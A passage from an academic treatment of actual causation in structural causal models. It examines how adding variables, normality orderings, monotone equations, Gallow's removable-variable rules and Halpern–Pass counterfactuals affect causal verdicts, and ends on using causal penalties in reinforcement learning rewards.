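The extra term is 0 unless someone intervenes on N, so the extension is conservative. Under the contingency W = 0, N = 0, setting X = 0 gives Y = 0, and N matches X as its equation requires. If X returns to 1 while N stays at 0, then Y = 1. As long as a world with W = 0 is normal enough, X = 1 now counts as a cause under the original definition, even though the normality ordering respects the equation for N. The updated definition also requires Y = 1 when only W is set to 0. In that case N returns to 1 along with X and Y is 0, so X = 1 is not a cause.

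### Two scanners

Conjunctions can still go from non-cause to cause. Halpern's Example 6.6 is a version of the vote with two scanners. A votes for a candidate, scanners B and C read the vote, and D combines the readings:

B = A, C = A, D = B ∧ C, WIN = A ∨ B ∨ D.

All the variables are 1, and all worlds are equally normal. Under the updated definition, B = 1 is a cause of the win because, in the contingency A = 0, the candidate wins if B = 1 and loses if B = 0. The conjunction B = 1 ∧ C = 1 is therefore not minimal, so it is not a cause.

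Adding D′ = B ∧ ¬A, with WIN = A ∨ D′ ∨ D, gives the model for which the three definitions earlier gave different verdicts. In that model, B = 1 ∧ C = 1 is a cause under the updated definition. B = 1 is no longer a cause by itself, because part (bᵘ) lets us reset D′ to its actual value of 0 in the contingency A = 0.

The last step adds D″ = D ∧ ¬A and sets WIN = A ∨ D′ ∨ D″. In the contingency A = 0, resetting D′ and D″ to their actual values, both 0, makes the candidate lose whatever the scanners read, so the conjunction is no longer a cause.

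| Model | B = 1 | C = 1 | B = 1 ∧ C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without D′ and D″ | Cause | Not part of any cause | Not a cause |
| With D′ | Part of a cause | Part of a cause | Cause |
| With D′ and D″ | Not part of any cause | Not part of any cause | Not a cause |

In this example, a world where a new variable departs from its equation is less normal than one where it doesn't. This ordering doesn't prevent the conjunction from becoming a cause at the first step, because D′ follows its equation in the conjunction's witness world, where A, B and C are all 0. The conjunction becomes a cause because adding D′ stops B = 1 from being a cause by itself, so the conjunction now satisfies minimality.

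Corollary 6.4 keeps a single event that is not a cause from becoming one, but the column for C = 1 shows that the event can still become *part* of a cause. In the first model, C can't affect the result, because D is 1 only when B is 1, and B = 1 is enough to win. Each of A = 1, B = 1 and D = 1 is a cause on its own, so no minimal conjunction includes C = 1 with any of them. But adding D′ makes C = 1 part of a cause.

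Halpern's Corollary 6.5 limits how often the verdict can change. Under the same assumptions, a conjunction that is a cause in one model and in a later extension is also a cause in every model in between. Suppose it were a cause in the first and third of three successive models but not in the second. By Theorem 6.3, some smaller conjunction would be a cause in the second model. That smaller conjunction can't be a cause in the first model, because the whole conjunction is minimal there. By the same theorem, a still smaller conjunction would then be a cause in the first model, which contradicts the minimality of the whole conjunction. The verdict on a conjunction can therefore go from no to yes and back to no, as it does with the scanners, but it can't then return to yes.

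### How much the assumption asks for

Halpern calls the assumption that the ordering respects the equations "quite a strong one". It causes difficulty because worlds don't include the context. A world where neither child throws a rock seems normal, but it departs from the equations for ST and BT in a context where both throw. If the ordering had to respect those equations too, Suzy's throw could not be a cause under any of the definitions. Halpern therefore imposes the condition only on new variables. He defends it on the grounds that the variables we leave out of a model typically take their expected values, which is why we don't notice them.

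To make the condition more plausible, he suggests giving each assassin three possible values: present and adding poison, present but not adding it, and absent. Absence is the normal value. If the assassin is actually absent, it is reasonable to treat any other value as abnormal, and the antidote never becomes a cause. The condition is harder to justify if an assassin is standing by the cup with poison in his pocket.

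The normality assumption is also harder to justify when something has already gone wrong. In the railway example, suppose that both tracks are blocked and the engineer's flip sends the train to the right, where it stops. If the left-hand blockage is part of the context, the flip is not a cause of the train's failure to arrive. If the modeller adds a variable LB for that blockage, the flip becomes a cause under the original and updated definitions, because the train would have arrived by the left-hand track in the contingency LB = 0. In his 2015 paper, Halpern credits this case to Schumacher, who pointed out that normality doesn't help here because a clear track is more normal than a blocked one. The normality ordering can't respect the equation for LB, so Corollary 6.4 doesn't apply. People often ask about causes after an accident or a breakdown, when variables left out of the model may well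 have abnormal values.

The condition can preserve a mistake even when it holds. If a model of the hospital starts with only the mains and the lights, the mains supply is not a cause of the lights being on, because the running generators are in the context. If a modeller then adds all the generators, with an ordering that respects their equations, the mains supply is still not a cause, since every witness requires the generators to be off. But if the generators had been in the model from the start, the condition would not have excluded the contingency in which they are off. Two modellers could therefore end up with the same variables and equations but disagree about whether the mains supply is a cause, because they added the variables in a different order.

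### Suzy's throw under the modified definition

The proof of Theorem 6.3 also works for the modified definition, without the step about part (bᵘ). Under this definition, a single event that is a cause already remains one when variables are added, because its witnesses hold variables only at their actual values and CE keeps the witness worlds normal enough. If the ordering respects the equations for all the new variables, the modified definition's verdict on a single event never changes.

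That is more stability than anyone should want. In the three-variable rock model, Suzy's throw is only part of a cause under the modified definition. Adding SH and BH was supposed to make it a cause by itself, but the witness for this is the world

ST = 0, BT = 1, SH = 0, BH = 0, BS = 0.

In the witness for Suzy's throw, Billy throws but neither rock hits (SH = BH = 0). The equation BH = BT ∧ ¬SH gives BH = 1 when Billy throws and Suzy's rock doesn't hit, so the witness is inadmissible if the normality ordering respects this equation. Suzy's throw alone has no other witness, because Billy's throw must keep its actual value of 1 and the bottle stays whole only if both SH and BH are 0.

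Billy's throw also becomes part of a cause again. If neither child throws, the equations set SH and BH to 0 and the bottle stays whole. As long as this world is normal enough, ST = 1 ∧ BT = 1 passes the modified test, and it is minimal because neither throw passes alone. Under the same assumption that keeps the verdict unchanged in the assassin example, the five-variable model therefore gives the same wrong verdict as the three-variable model, even though SH and BH record whose rock hit the bottle.

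The updated definition avoids this problem because it already counts both throws as causes in the three-variable model, so adding SH and BH only has to remove Billy's. For Suzy's throw, it uses the contingency BT = 0. In the resulting world neither child throws, both new variables follow their equations, and only ST and BT depart from theirs. Billy's throw fails part (b), where we set BH to 0 although he throws and Suzy doesn't. That world is as odd as the modified definition's witness, but the normality requirement doesn't apply to part (b).

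This escape depends on Billy's throw being in the starting model. Suppose the modeller starts with only ST and BS, leaving Billy's throw in the context, and then adds BT, SH and BH with an ordering that respects all three equations. Suzy's throw is not a cause in the starting model, so by Corollary 6.4 it never becomes one, even under the updated definition.

The obvious reply is that the normality ordering need not respect the equation for BH. Children's rocks often miss, so a world where Billy's rock misses might be normal enough to serve as a witness. Halpern and Hitchcock do something similar in another case of preemption, where an assassin poisons a drink and a backup would have poisoned it if he hadn't. Their witness is a world where neither adds poison, although under the backup's equation she would add it if the assassin didn't. They rank this world above the actual one because poisoning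 is wrong and unusual, and they acknowledge that this is an exception to their general assumption that variables typically follow their equations.

They also show that adding a variable for whether the backup is ready avoids the exception. In the contingency where she isn't ready, she adds no poison and her equation holds. This solution can't make the assassin's act a cause by itself under the modified definition, because the backup actually was ready. If the readiness variable is also new, the ordering can't respect its equation either, so the exception now applies to that variable.

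Halpern's treatment of Hall's railway shows how much then depends on judgement. He denies that the flip is a cause of the arrival because its witness is abnormal, but the witness for Suzy's throw has the same structure. Both depart from an equation, and he needs to reject the first and keep the second. Rocks may miss more often than trains vanish at a junction, but both throws in the rock story are perfectly accurate, and a modeller who exempts BH from the condition loses the theorem's guarantee for that variable.

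*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) restricts witnesses more directly, by using the modified definition with a list of the variables that a witness may hold fixed. Leaving BH off such a list would have the same effect on Suzy's throw as requiring witnesses to respect BH's equation. Grading causes would avoid the conflict, since Suzy's throw could keep an abnormal witness while Billy's has none. But the assassins' witnesses would also remain, with low grades, so the yes-or-no verdicts would still alternate.

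### Where the ordering comes from

Halpern and Hitchcock allow the normality ordering to have several sources. A world may be abnormal because it is statistically rare, because someone in it breaks a moral rule, a law or an office policy, or because a heart or an engine in it doesn't work as it should. They cite experiments in which such norms affect people's causal judgements. In one, by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, administrative assistants may take a receptionist's pens, but professors are supposed to buy their own. Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, leaving the receptionist without one when she needs it. Each act is a but-for cause of the problem. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants gave an average rating of 2.2 to the claim that the professor caused the problem and −1.2 to the same claim about the assistant.

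Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7 and found a smaller gap between the ratings, 4.05 and 2.51. When the professor was also allowed to take pens, the ratings were 3.0 and 3.53. So the norm seems to matter, but these results concern what people say about causes, and a definition doesn't have to follow every such judgement.

The norm also has to be usable before anyone knows the causal verdict. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that a rule against taking pens meets this requirement, but a rule such as "don't cause problems" doesn't. To tell whether someone broke the second rule, one must already know what caused the problem.

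People with different norms can accept the same equations and still disagree about causes. Suppose a neighbour doesn't water some flowers and they die in hot weather. The witness for the neighbour's omission is a world where she waters them and they live. Someone who thinks omissions are never causes can rank this world as less normal than the actual one. Someone who thinks omissions are always causes can rank the two worlds as equally normal, but then every other neighbour who didn't water the flowers is a cause too. On a third view, the ranking depends on whether the neighbour had promised to water them. Halpern and Hitchcock consider it an advantage that their framework can represent all these views, and they leave the choice between them to further argument.

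A modeller can make every causal claim false by ranking the actual world above all others in the normality ordering. Every witness changes the candidate's value, so its world always differs from the actual one and ranks below it. No ordering can turn a single non-cause into a cause, since the normality requirement only makes the test harder to pass.

When a model is extended, the disagreement can be about the normality ordering rather than the variables. Two modellers can agree on the equations of M₁ and on how normal the worlds of M₀ are, and their orderings for M₁ can both satisfy CE. But if only one of them considers X₁ = 0 abnormal, A = 1 is a cause for only one of them, even though neither is wrong about what would happen under any intervention.

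Halpern and Hitchcock accept that norms affect judgements of actual causation. They write in *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013) that "the causal model represents the objective core of causation", while actual causation goes beyond it. People use judgements of actual causation to assign responsibility or decide what to fix, so it is reasonable for norms to play a role. A lawyer who relies on a normality ordering would have to defend it. This is a reasonable account of why people disagree, but it means that Corollary 6.4 can't settle a dispute between people who don't already agree about what is normal.

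### Can better models replace normality?

Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer argue in *Cause Without Default* that a definition of actual causation doesn't need normality. Halpern says they rely on the antidote example and others. Adding the variable PN, for whether the antidote neutralized any poison, stops the antidote from being a cause, and this requires no judgement about how normal poisoning is. On this view, the original mistake was in the model. In a paper on what makes a causal model apt, McDonald quotes their remark that one may ask "whether the representation is faithful to reality".

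Nappo (2016), in *Causal Models and Default*, also criticizes Halpern's and others' arguments for adding a normality ordering. Rosenberg and Glymour (2018), in *Review of Joseph Halpern, Actual Causality*, object that the normality conditions undermine the basic theory's ability to handle various cases plausibly. An older objection, which Halpern and Hitchcock trace to Mill and Lewis, is that there is no philosophical basis for picking out one cause and treating the rest as background conditions. On that view, oxygen is as much a cause of a fire as the match, and people leave it out only because they take it for granted.

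Halpern agrees that adding PN is arguably the better treatment of the antidote, but he doesn't think extra variables can always replace normality. He points out that people do seem to take normality into account, and that it helps with some examples. In one from Livengood, Jack and Jill don't vote in an overwhelmingly Republican district. Jack would normally have voted Republican and Jill Democrat. In a simple model, both abstentions are causes of the Republican victory, because each would have mattered if enough other people had voted differently. Halpern says that normality distinguishes the two abstentions, since voting Democrat would be abnormal for Jack but not for Jill.

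This example supports grading causes more strongly than it supports excluding them. Jill's witness also requires many committed Republicans to vote Democrat, which is abnormal in that district. Under Halpern and Hitchcock's guidelines, a world that is more typical than the actual world in one respect and less typical in others is usually incomparable to it. Jill's abstention would then not be a cause either, though it could still have a better witness than Jack's.

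Halpern's strongest reply is that no theorem guarantees that extra variables can do everything normality does, and there may be examples where they can't. The earlier results on conservative extensions confirm this. Under the updated definition, a conservative extension can stop a single event from being a cause only if the event is not a cause under the modified definition. Oxygen is a but-for cause of the fire, so no conservative extension can stop it from counting as a cause, but a normality ordering can do so by ranking a world without oxygen below the actual one.

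Blanchard and Schaffer can answer that oxygen really is a cause, so it doesn't need to be removed. That answer is less convincing for the bodyguard whose antidote only counteracts poison that an assassin adds because of the antidote. No conservative extension can stop that antidote from counting as a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock exclude it by treating an assassin who adds poison even without the antidote as less normal than one who adds it only when the antidote is present.

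## Models and definitions that give the same verdict after variables are added

Restricting a model's equations can make verdicts stable, as can assumptions about normality. An equation is monotone if changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. When every equation in a model is monotone, adding variables has much less effect on the modified definition's verdicts. Fault trees meet this condition because their gates are all "and" or "or".

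### Fault trees

In the fault tree for the Utrecht lock, an AND gate combines the failures of the public (PF) and the operator (OF) into a failed alert, and an OR gate at the top combines that with an electricity failure (EF):

AF = PF ∧ OF, LF = EF ∨ AF.

Engineers mostly analyse such trees before a failure. They look for minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of component failures that would make the system fail. Here these are {EF} and {PF, OF}. Caltais and colleagues instead start from a failure that has happened and work out which events caused it under each of the three definitions.

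Under the original definition, a component's failure is a cause if the tree has a path from the component to the top such that every variable on the path is actually 1 and no AND gate on the path shares an input with an OR gate on it. If we set the other inputs of each OR gate on the path to 0 and those of each AND gate to 1, each gate copies the variable before it on the path, so the system fails if and only if the component does. The AND and OR gates can't share an input because it would have to be both 0 and 1. If a variable on the path were actually 0, part (b) would let us reset it to 0, and the component's failure would no longer make the system fail.

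Suppose again that the electricity and the public fail but the operator acts. The public's path to the top goes through AF, which is 0, so the public's failure is not a cause, although it is one in the model without AF. But we can also draw the tree with different gates:

G = EF ∨ PF, H = EF ∨ OF, LF = G ∧ H.

The lock fails in the same circumstances as before. G and H are both 1, so the path from PF through G to the top contains only 1s, and the public's failure is a cause again. Caltais and colleagues accept such differences because a gate represents a real event that might happen for reasons the tree leaves out.

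The updated definition adds a third condition, that the system must still fail when we set all side inputs to the path's OR gates to 0 and let every other variable follow its equation. In the second tree, this means setting EF to 0. H is then also 0 and the lock opens, so the public's failure is not a cause in either tree under the updated definition.

The gates can still matter under the updated definition. Suppose a carelessly drawn tree lists two ways for a plant to shut down: the pump fails (P), or the pump and the alarm both fail (Q = P ∧ A). The alarm doesn't affect whether the plant shuts down, and when both fail (P = A = 1), the alarm's failure is not a cause of the shutdown. Now add a variable S = P for the signal that the pump sends when it fails, and let the plant shut down if S ∨ Q. This is a conservative extension. But if we hold S at 0 while the pump fails, the shutdown depends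 on the alarm, so the alarm's failure becomes a cause under both older definitions.

Caltais and colleagues prove that in a fault tree where no event feeds into more than one gate, a component's failure is a cause under the original and updated definitions exactly when it belongs to a minimal cut set whose members all failed. The minimal cut sets depend only on which combinations of failures bring the system down, so if these combinations are the same in two such trees, the trees give the same verdicts on the components. The theorem does not apply to the second tree for the lock, where EF feeds into both G and H, or to the plant, where P has two uses.

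Under the modified definition, the causes depend only on which repairs would have kept the system working, not on the shape of the tree. If all three failures occur at the lock, the causes are EF = 1 ∧ PF = 1 and EF = 1 ∧ OF = 1, because the electricity must be repaired along with one of the other two. The paper's worked example gives PF and OF as the pair, but if only those were repaired, the electricity failure would still keep the lock shut. Under the older definitions, each of the three failures is a cause by itself.

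The modified definition is also the easiest to compute here. Checking a proposed cause takes at most quadratic time, since it means evaluating the tree with all the candidates repaired, then again with each one in turn left unrepaired. Under the original and updated definitions, this check is NP-complete, because the search for a path without clashing gates can encode a hard logic problem. However, only 10 of 54 real fault trees in a benchmark collection had a path with clashing gates. Listing every cause under the modified definition can still take exponential time, but engineers already have methods for it, because the task amounts to finding minimal cut sets in a tree with its AND and OR gates exchanged.

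### Why monotone equations help

The earlier argument about repairs in fault trees works for any model with two-valued variables and monotone equations, where the effect is Y = 1. Let C be a set of candidate variables, all actually 1. A variable that is actually 0 can't belong to a minimal cause, because raising it to 1 never helps make Y equal 0. Setting C to 0 can't raise any other variable, so holding some of the others at their actual values never helps make Y equal 0 either. The modified test therefore reduces to [C←0](Y = 0).

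This formula contains only old variables, so by Lemma 4.3 every conservative extension preserves it. The same is true for each subset of C, so minimality doesn't change either. If the extended model is also monotone, the modified definition gives the same verdict on any conjunction of old events.

Majority voting, for example, is monotone. In the election won 11–0, any six votes together are a cause of the victory under the modified definition, and they remain a cause no matter how many monotone scanners and tallies the modeller adds. The vote-scanner examples in which adding variables changed the verdict all included a negation, as in D′ = B ∧ ¬A.

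The guarantee doesn't cover being *part of* a cause, because added variables can appear in new conjunctions. In the hospital example where the generators are already running, every equation is monotone, but adding the last generator to the model still makes the mains supply part of a cause, in a conjunction with all the generators.

The equation for standby generators, Gᵢ = ¬P, isn't monotone, so the guarantee fails altogether. It also fails for the rock model because BH = BT ∧ ¬SH contains a negation. If Suzy didn't throw, BH would rise to 1, so holding it at 0 helps keep the bottle whole.

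Relabelling the variables can't remove this negation. We could replace BH with a variable for Billy's rock *not* hitting, but then the bottle's equation would need a negation. SH has a positive effect on the shattering directly and a negative effect through BH. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 on BH reverses both steps of the route through BH, so their combined effect is still negative. Any case in which one process brings about an effect and also stops a backup has this structure. Monotone models are therefore useful for many engineering failures and votes, but they exclude the cases of preemption that the Halpern–Pearl definitions were partly designed to handle.

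### Why full stability is too much to ask

Could a different definition give stable verdicts in every model? Not if it also has to distinguish Suzy from Billy.

Suppose a definition gives the same verdicts in a model and in every conservative extension of it. The three-variable rock model treats the two children alike, so the definition must give their throws the same verdict. The five-variable model is a conservative extension of the three-variable model, so the throws must get that verdict there too, even though Suzy's rock hit the bottle and Billy's didn't. Adding information about what is normal doesn't distinguish the throws if it is equally normal for either child to throw.

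The but-for test gives the same verdict after any conservative extension, but it counts neither throw as a cause. A definition that gives the usual verdict on preemption must change its verdict under some conservative extensions, so anyone who wants both the usual verdict and stability must say which variables a modeller can safely leave out.

### Gallow's removable variables

In *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, Gallow (2018) proposes two rules for leaving variables out. In his models, exogenous variables can be causes, and each possible value of a variable is either *default* (the state something stays in unless acted upon) or *deviant*. A variable's parents are the variables in its equation, and it is their child.

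- **Exogenous reduction.** A modeller may delete an exogenous variable and put its actual value into the equations.
- **Endogenous reduction.** A modeller may delete an endogenous variable with one parent and at most one child, provided that the parent isn't also a parent of the child. The deleted variable's equation takes its place in the child's equation.

Both rules require that each remaining equation can still produce every value of its variable. Suppose a match lights if someone strikes it and oxygen is present. If there is oxygen, we can delete the oxygen variable, which leaves an equation under which the match lights if someone strikes it. If there isn't, deleting the variable would leave an equation under which the match never lights, which wrongly implies that striking it could never matter.

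Gallow wants a definition whose verdicts survive these deletions, and the Halpern–Pearl definitions fail this test. He shows the problem with a network of neurons, A to E, that has the same structure as the rock model. His C and A correspond to the throws by Suzy and Billy, D and B to their rocks' hitting, and E to the shattering. In the rock notation, with Billy's hit depending directly on Suzy's throw, the equations are

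SH = ST, BH = BT ∧ ¬ST, BS = SH ∨ BH.

Suzy and Billy both throw. We first delete BT, whose actual value is 1. BH then has only one parent, ST, so we can delete BH too under the second rule.

| Model | Equations | Is Suzy's throw a cause under the Halpern–Pearl definitions? |
|---|---|---|
| Full | SH = ST, BH = BT ∧ ¬ST, BS = SH ∨ BH | Yes |
| Without BT | SH = ST, BH = ¬ST, BS = SH ∨ BH | Yes |
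| Without BT and BH | SH = ST, BS = SH ∨ ¬ST | No |

In the first two models, the witness holds BH at 0. In the last model, the bottle shatters whenever Suzy doesn't throw, whatever the modeller does to SH, so her throw is not a cause under any of the three definitions.

Gallow's first rule requires the two models to agree only for the deleted variable's actual value, whereas Definition 4.2 requires them to agree in every context, so a deletion he allows need not be a conservative extension in reverse. For example, the model without BT is accurate if Billy throws and wrong if he doesn't. This difference is harmless when the question is what caused one particular event.

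Gallow's second rule is much narrower than Definition 4.2, because it covers only a variable that forms a link in a chain. AF in the lock example and PN in the coffee example each have two parents, so he doesn't require verdicts to stay the same when these variables are deleted. The copy N = ST, which made Suzy's throw a cause, has one parent and one child, but ST also affects the bottle directly, so the rule doesn't cover N either.

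Gallow also does not require the three-variable and five-variable rock models to agree. He considers the three-variable model incorrect, because BS = ST ∨ BT implies that the two throws affect the bottle along separate paths. Rejecting this model lets him avoid the conflict between stability and the usual verdict on Suzy. The model still meets Hitchcock's two standards for a causal model, however.

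### Causal paths

Gallow begins with *local dependence*. A variable locally depends on one of its parents if changing that parent, while holding the other parents at their actual values, would change the variable's value. This is like the modified definition's test, applied to a single equation. He then looks for a path of such dependences from the candidate cause to the effect.

In the full rock model, SH depends on ST, and BS locally depends on SH because BH is actually 0. Both dependences also hold in the model without BT and BH. In that model BS = SH ∨ ¬ST, so with ST held at 1, the bottle stays whole if SH is 0. Suzy's throw is therefore a cause in both models.

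A path of dependence isn't always enough for causation. Suppose a dog bites Michael's right hand, so he hails a taxi with his left, and the taxi stops. The bite explains why he hails with his left hand rather than his right, but the taxi stops because he hails with his left hand rather than not at all. The two steps compare hailing with his left hand to different alternatives, so they don't show that the bite caused the taxi to stop.

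Gallow therefore gives each variable on the path one alternative value, its *contrast*. The path is causal if three conditions hold:

1. Each variable has its actual value rather than its contrast because the variable before it has its actual value rather than its contrast.
2. The first and last variables have deviant values and default contrasts.
3. If a variable on the path also affects a later one by a side route, then both have deviant values and default contrasts. (To test for such an effect, the modeller holds the variables between them on the path at their contrasts.)

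Local dependence is enough for a step from one deviant value to another if both contrasts are default. Any other step requires ordinary but-for dependence, with the rest of the model following its equations.

The second condition deals with cases like that of a boulder that rolls towards a hiker, who sees it coming and jumps aside. He survives because he jumps, and he jumps because of the boulder, but it would be odd to say that the boulder caused him to survive. Gallow treats survival as a default state, so the path from the boulder to the hiker's survival doesn't count as causal.

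The third condition matters when a variable promotes an effect along one path and works against it along another. Suzy's throw breaks the bottle but also stops Billy's rock from breaking it. The throw and the shattering are both deviant, so the path is still causal. In Hall's railway example, flipping the switch sends the train along the right-hand track and keeps it off the left. If neither position of the switch is more deviant than the other, the flip is not a cause of the train's arrival.

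Gallow proves that his two rules never create or destroy a causal path. An exogenous variable has no parents, so it can't lie between two others on a path, and replacing it with its actual value doesn't change the relevant dependences. When the modeller deletes a variable in the middle of a path, the steps on either side combine into one, because they use the same contrast for that variable. The third condition covers the remaining difficulty, where the variable before the deleted one also affects the variable after it by another route.

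Gallow also allows paths to fork, so that several events can jointly cause an effect. If both rocks hit the bottle at once, the two throws jointly cause the shattering, as they do under the modified definition. He is inclined to say that neither throw causes it individually, but he leaves this choice to the reader.

### The price of Gallow's stability

Default values now have to distinguish cases that the equations distinguished before. Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, gives the equations for Hall's railway and for a case of preemption like Suzy's. The two sets differ only because the second includes a variable for the backup, here Billy's throw. Exogenous reduction deletes that variable, which makes the two sets the same. If flipping the switch and the train's arrival were both deviant, Gallow's definition would count the flip as a cause, just as it counts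 Suzy's throw.

Gallow acknowledges that a theory of this kind is incomplete without an independent account of which values are default. His examples use neurons because it seems natural to treat firing as deviant and not firing as default, but people's actions are often harder to classify.

Stability also forces some verdicts that many people would reject. Suppose a ball is flying towards a window and Carol catches it. If she hadn't, Alan, who was standing behind her, would have. Many people would say that Carol's catch kept the window whole. But if we delete the removable variables from this model, we get

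E = C ∧ ¬D, D = C,

where E = 1 means that the window breaks, C that Carol makes the catch, and D that her catch stops the ball. Deleting the removable variables from the boulder model gives the same equations, with E as the hiker's death, C as the boulder's fall and D as his jump. In both cases, E is actually 0 and C and D are 1. If an intact window and a living hiker are both default states, a stable definition has to treat the two cases alike. Gallow denies that the boulder caused the hiker to survive, so he also denies that Carol's catch, by itself, kept the window whole.

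| Case | Is there a causal path, on Gallow's definition? | Is the event a cause by itself under the modified definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw, when her rock hits first | Yes | Yes, if the model includes BH |
| Suzy's throw, when both rocks hit at once | Only from both throws jointly | No, only part of a cause |
| Carol's catch, with Alan behind her | No | Yes, if the model includes Alan's catch |
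| The boulder's fall, for the hiker's survival | No | Yes, if the model includes the boulder's approach |

Beckers gives an example that makes this kind of verdict look worse. A trainee assassin shoots a victim, and his supervisor would have fired if he had lost his nerve. The victim reaches hospital alive, and a trainee surgeon removes the bullet. Her supervisor would have operated if she hadn't. The two trainees' actions have the same structure, and it seems natural to say that her action saved the victim, just as his would have caused a death.

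Beckers directs this example at Holger Andreas and Mario Günther's theory, but it is also a problem for Gallow's. If survival is a default, there is no causal path from the operation to the survival, which also doesn't depend on the operation because the supervisor was ready. Gallow suggests in a footnote that what counts as default may depend on other facts, so that death might be the default for someone already poisoned. The operation could then be a cause. But death might then also be the default for a hiker in the path of a boulder, and the boulder's fall would again count as a cause of his survival.

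Gallow also leaves open whether every but-for cause is a cause. Suppose Bob promised to water a neighbour's plant and Carlos made no such promise. Neither waters it, and it dies. If breaking a promise is deviant and failing to water someone else's plant is otherwise default, there is a causal path to the plant's death from Bob's omission but not from Carlos's. If the definition also counted every but-for cause as a cause, Carlos's omission would be one too. Both versions of the definition are stable under the two rules, so stability doesn't settle the question.

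Andreas and Günther, in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, call the 2021 version of Gallow's theory the strongest competitor to their own but argue that theirs fits our causal judgements better. These judgements are unreliable evidence. Beckers points out that Andreas and Günther first attributed the difference between preemption and switching to the structure of the equations, and later to what is deviant.

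### Which models are apt?

Gallow's rules don't stop an analyst from choosing variables to get a verdict. If the analyst adds the copy N = ST to the three-variable rock model, BS locally depends on Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause by itself on Gallow's definition too. Adding the matching copy of Billy's throw instead makes his throw a cause by itself. Neither copy is removable, so the theory allows both results. Gallow can reject either model only by saying that it is incorrect.

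McDonald explains in *Essential Structure for Causal Models* that a theory of this kind therefore has two parts: a recipe for reading causes off a model, and an account of which models are apt, or suitable for the recipe. Most of the literature has concentrated on the recipe, but McDonald argues that the account of aptness has become pressing because stories that seem to call for different verdicts can have matching equations. Halpern and Gallow respond by adding information about what is normal or default. McDonald instead proposes a new principle of aptness, partly because people who regard causation as an objective relation have reason to keep norms out of it.

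An aptness requirement seems the right way to rule out the scoreboard copy, because its equation makes false predictions about what would happen to the bottle. The three-variable rock model is harder to fault because it makes no false predictions. Rejecting it requires a rule that excludes some true models for leaving out too much, and the rule has to identify what is missing without relying on the verdict that Suzy's throw was the cause. Gallow's rules cover which variables a modeller can delete from a correct model, but not how to tell that the original model was correct. In *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, McDonald quotes Gallow's 2016 remark that relatively little had been done to clarify what such models represent about the world.

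We might try to avoid choosing a model by counting an event as a cause if it is a cause in at least one correct model, or only if it is a cause in all of them. Gallow notes that the first rule makes it hard to show that an event is not a cause, and the second makes it hard to show that it is. Both rules still require an account of what makes a model correct.

### Defining causes without causal models

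Halpern and Pass take a different approach, which at first seems to avoid the choice of variables. Their definition applies to any framework that gives truth conditions for counterfactuals, including David Lewis's, in which "if A were true, B would be true" means roughly that B is true in the possible worlds most similar to ours where A is true. A statement φ is a cause of ψ if:

1. φ and ψ are both true.
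2. There is a true statement τ, from a permitted set, such that if φ were false and τ were still true, ψ would be false.
3. No logically weaker statement from the permitted set could replace φ in the second condition.

In other words, φ is a but-for cause of ψ, given τ. If the permitted statements are conjunctions of primitive events, the definition agrees with the modified definition in causal models. Halpern and Pass also have to permit some statements with "or" for Lewis-style worlds to give the same verdicts as a matching causal model. For example, "Suzy and Billy both throw" is false if just one of them holds back, but the bottle stays whole only if both hold back. Holding fixed the statement "both throw or neither does", which is true in the actual world, ensures that the comparison is with a world where neither throws.

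The verdict now depends on the permitted set of statements, as it depended before on the list of variables. Suppose the possible worlds include all the facts about who throws, whose rock hits and whether the bottle shatters, and match the five-variable rock model. If τ may mention only the throws and the bottle, Suzy's throw is not a cause by itself, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, but if τ may also be "Billy's rock doesn't hit", her throw is a cause. The worlds and the similarities between them are the same in both cases.

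A larger set can also produce the wrong verdict. Halpern and Pass consider the statement "Suzy's rock doesn't hit or Billy's doesn't", which is true because Billy's doesn't. They count a counterfactual in a causal model as true if some setting of the variables it mentions satisfies its "if" clause and makes its conclusion true. We can therefore suppose that neither rock hits, which satisfies the statement and leaves the bottle whole. Billy's throw then passes the test and counts as a cause.

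With no restriction on "or", any true statement passes the test as a cause of any other true statement. For any true φ and ψ, let τ be "φ is true or ψ is false". τ is true because φ is. But if φ were false and τ were still true, ψ would have to be false, so φ passes the test as a cause of ψ.

The verdict also depends on the choice of possible worlds. In a causal model, supposing that Billy doesn't throw leaves Suzy's throw unchanged. In a Lewis-style framework, the most similar world where Billy doesn't throw might be one where circumstances were different and neither child threw. The bottle would then have stayed whole, so Billy's throw would count as a cause. Halpern and Pass show that including the background circumstances in τ can prevent this, but that is another choice about what to hold fixed.

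Halpern and Pass's framework has the advantage of separating two questions that a causal model combines. Adding BH to a causal model supplies new information about how the bottle broke and also lets the modeller hold that information fixed. In their framework, two people can agree on every counterfactual and disagree only about which statements are permitted.

It can also give a different verdict where the Halpern–Pearl definition seems to count too many things as causes. Suppose Bob could stop a bomb by entering a secret 100-digit code, but he runs away and it explodes. On the modified definition, his running away is a cause, because there is a code that would have stopped the bomb. If the permitted set contains no statements with "or" or "not", the verdict depends on which code he would have entered had he stayed, so his running away is a cause only if he knew the right one. Halpern and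 Pass find this more reasonable for a long code. For a one-digit code, where he could have tried every digit, they think the Halpern–Pearl verdict is arguably right. They are still studying how the permitted set affects the definition, including the option of allowing "or" only between normal alternatives.

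## What an added variable does to a penalty for causing harm

The verdicts discussed so far concern past events, but a designer could also use them to train an AI agent. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward after each action and learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns a high total reward. If the designer reduces the reward whenever the agent was an actual cause of harm, adding a variable that changes the causal verdict also changes the reward, and may change what the agent learns to do.

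### Why penalize causes and not every bad outcome

The simplest penalty applies whenever the bad outcome occurs, whoever caused it. Herlau (2022), in *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, shows how this can go wrong. Albert is camping in a dry forest. A safe site gives him a reward of 10. An unsafe site is easier to reach and gives him 20, but his campfire there will burn down the forest, which carries a penalty of 100. An arsonist will also always burn down the forest. Safe camping scores 10 − 100 = −90 and unsafe camping scores 20 − 100 = −80. The penalty is the same either way, so an agent that maximizes reward learns to camp unsafely.

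*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts an individual as harmed by an action if the outcome is worse than it would have been under an alternative that does less well on average. Comparing outcomes does not show that choosing the unsafe site harms the forest, because the forest burns whichever site Albert chooses. The but-for test fails for the same reason.

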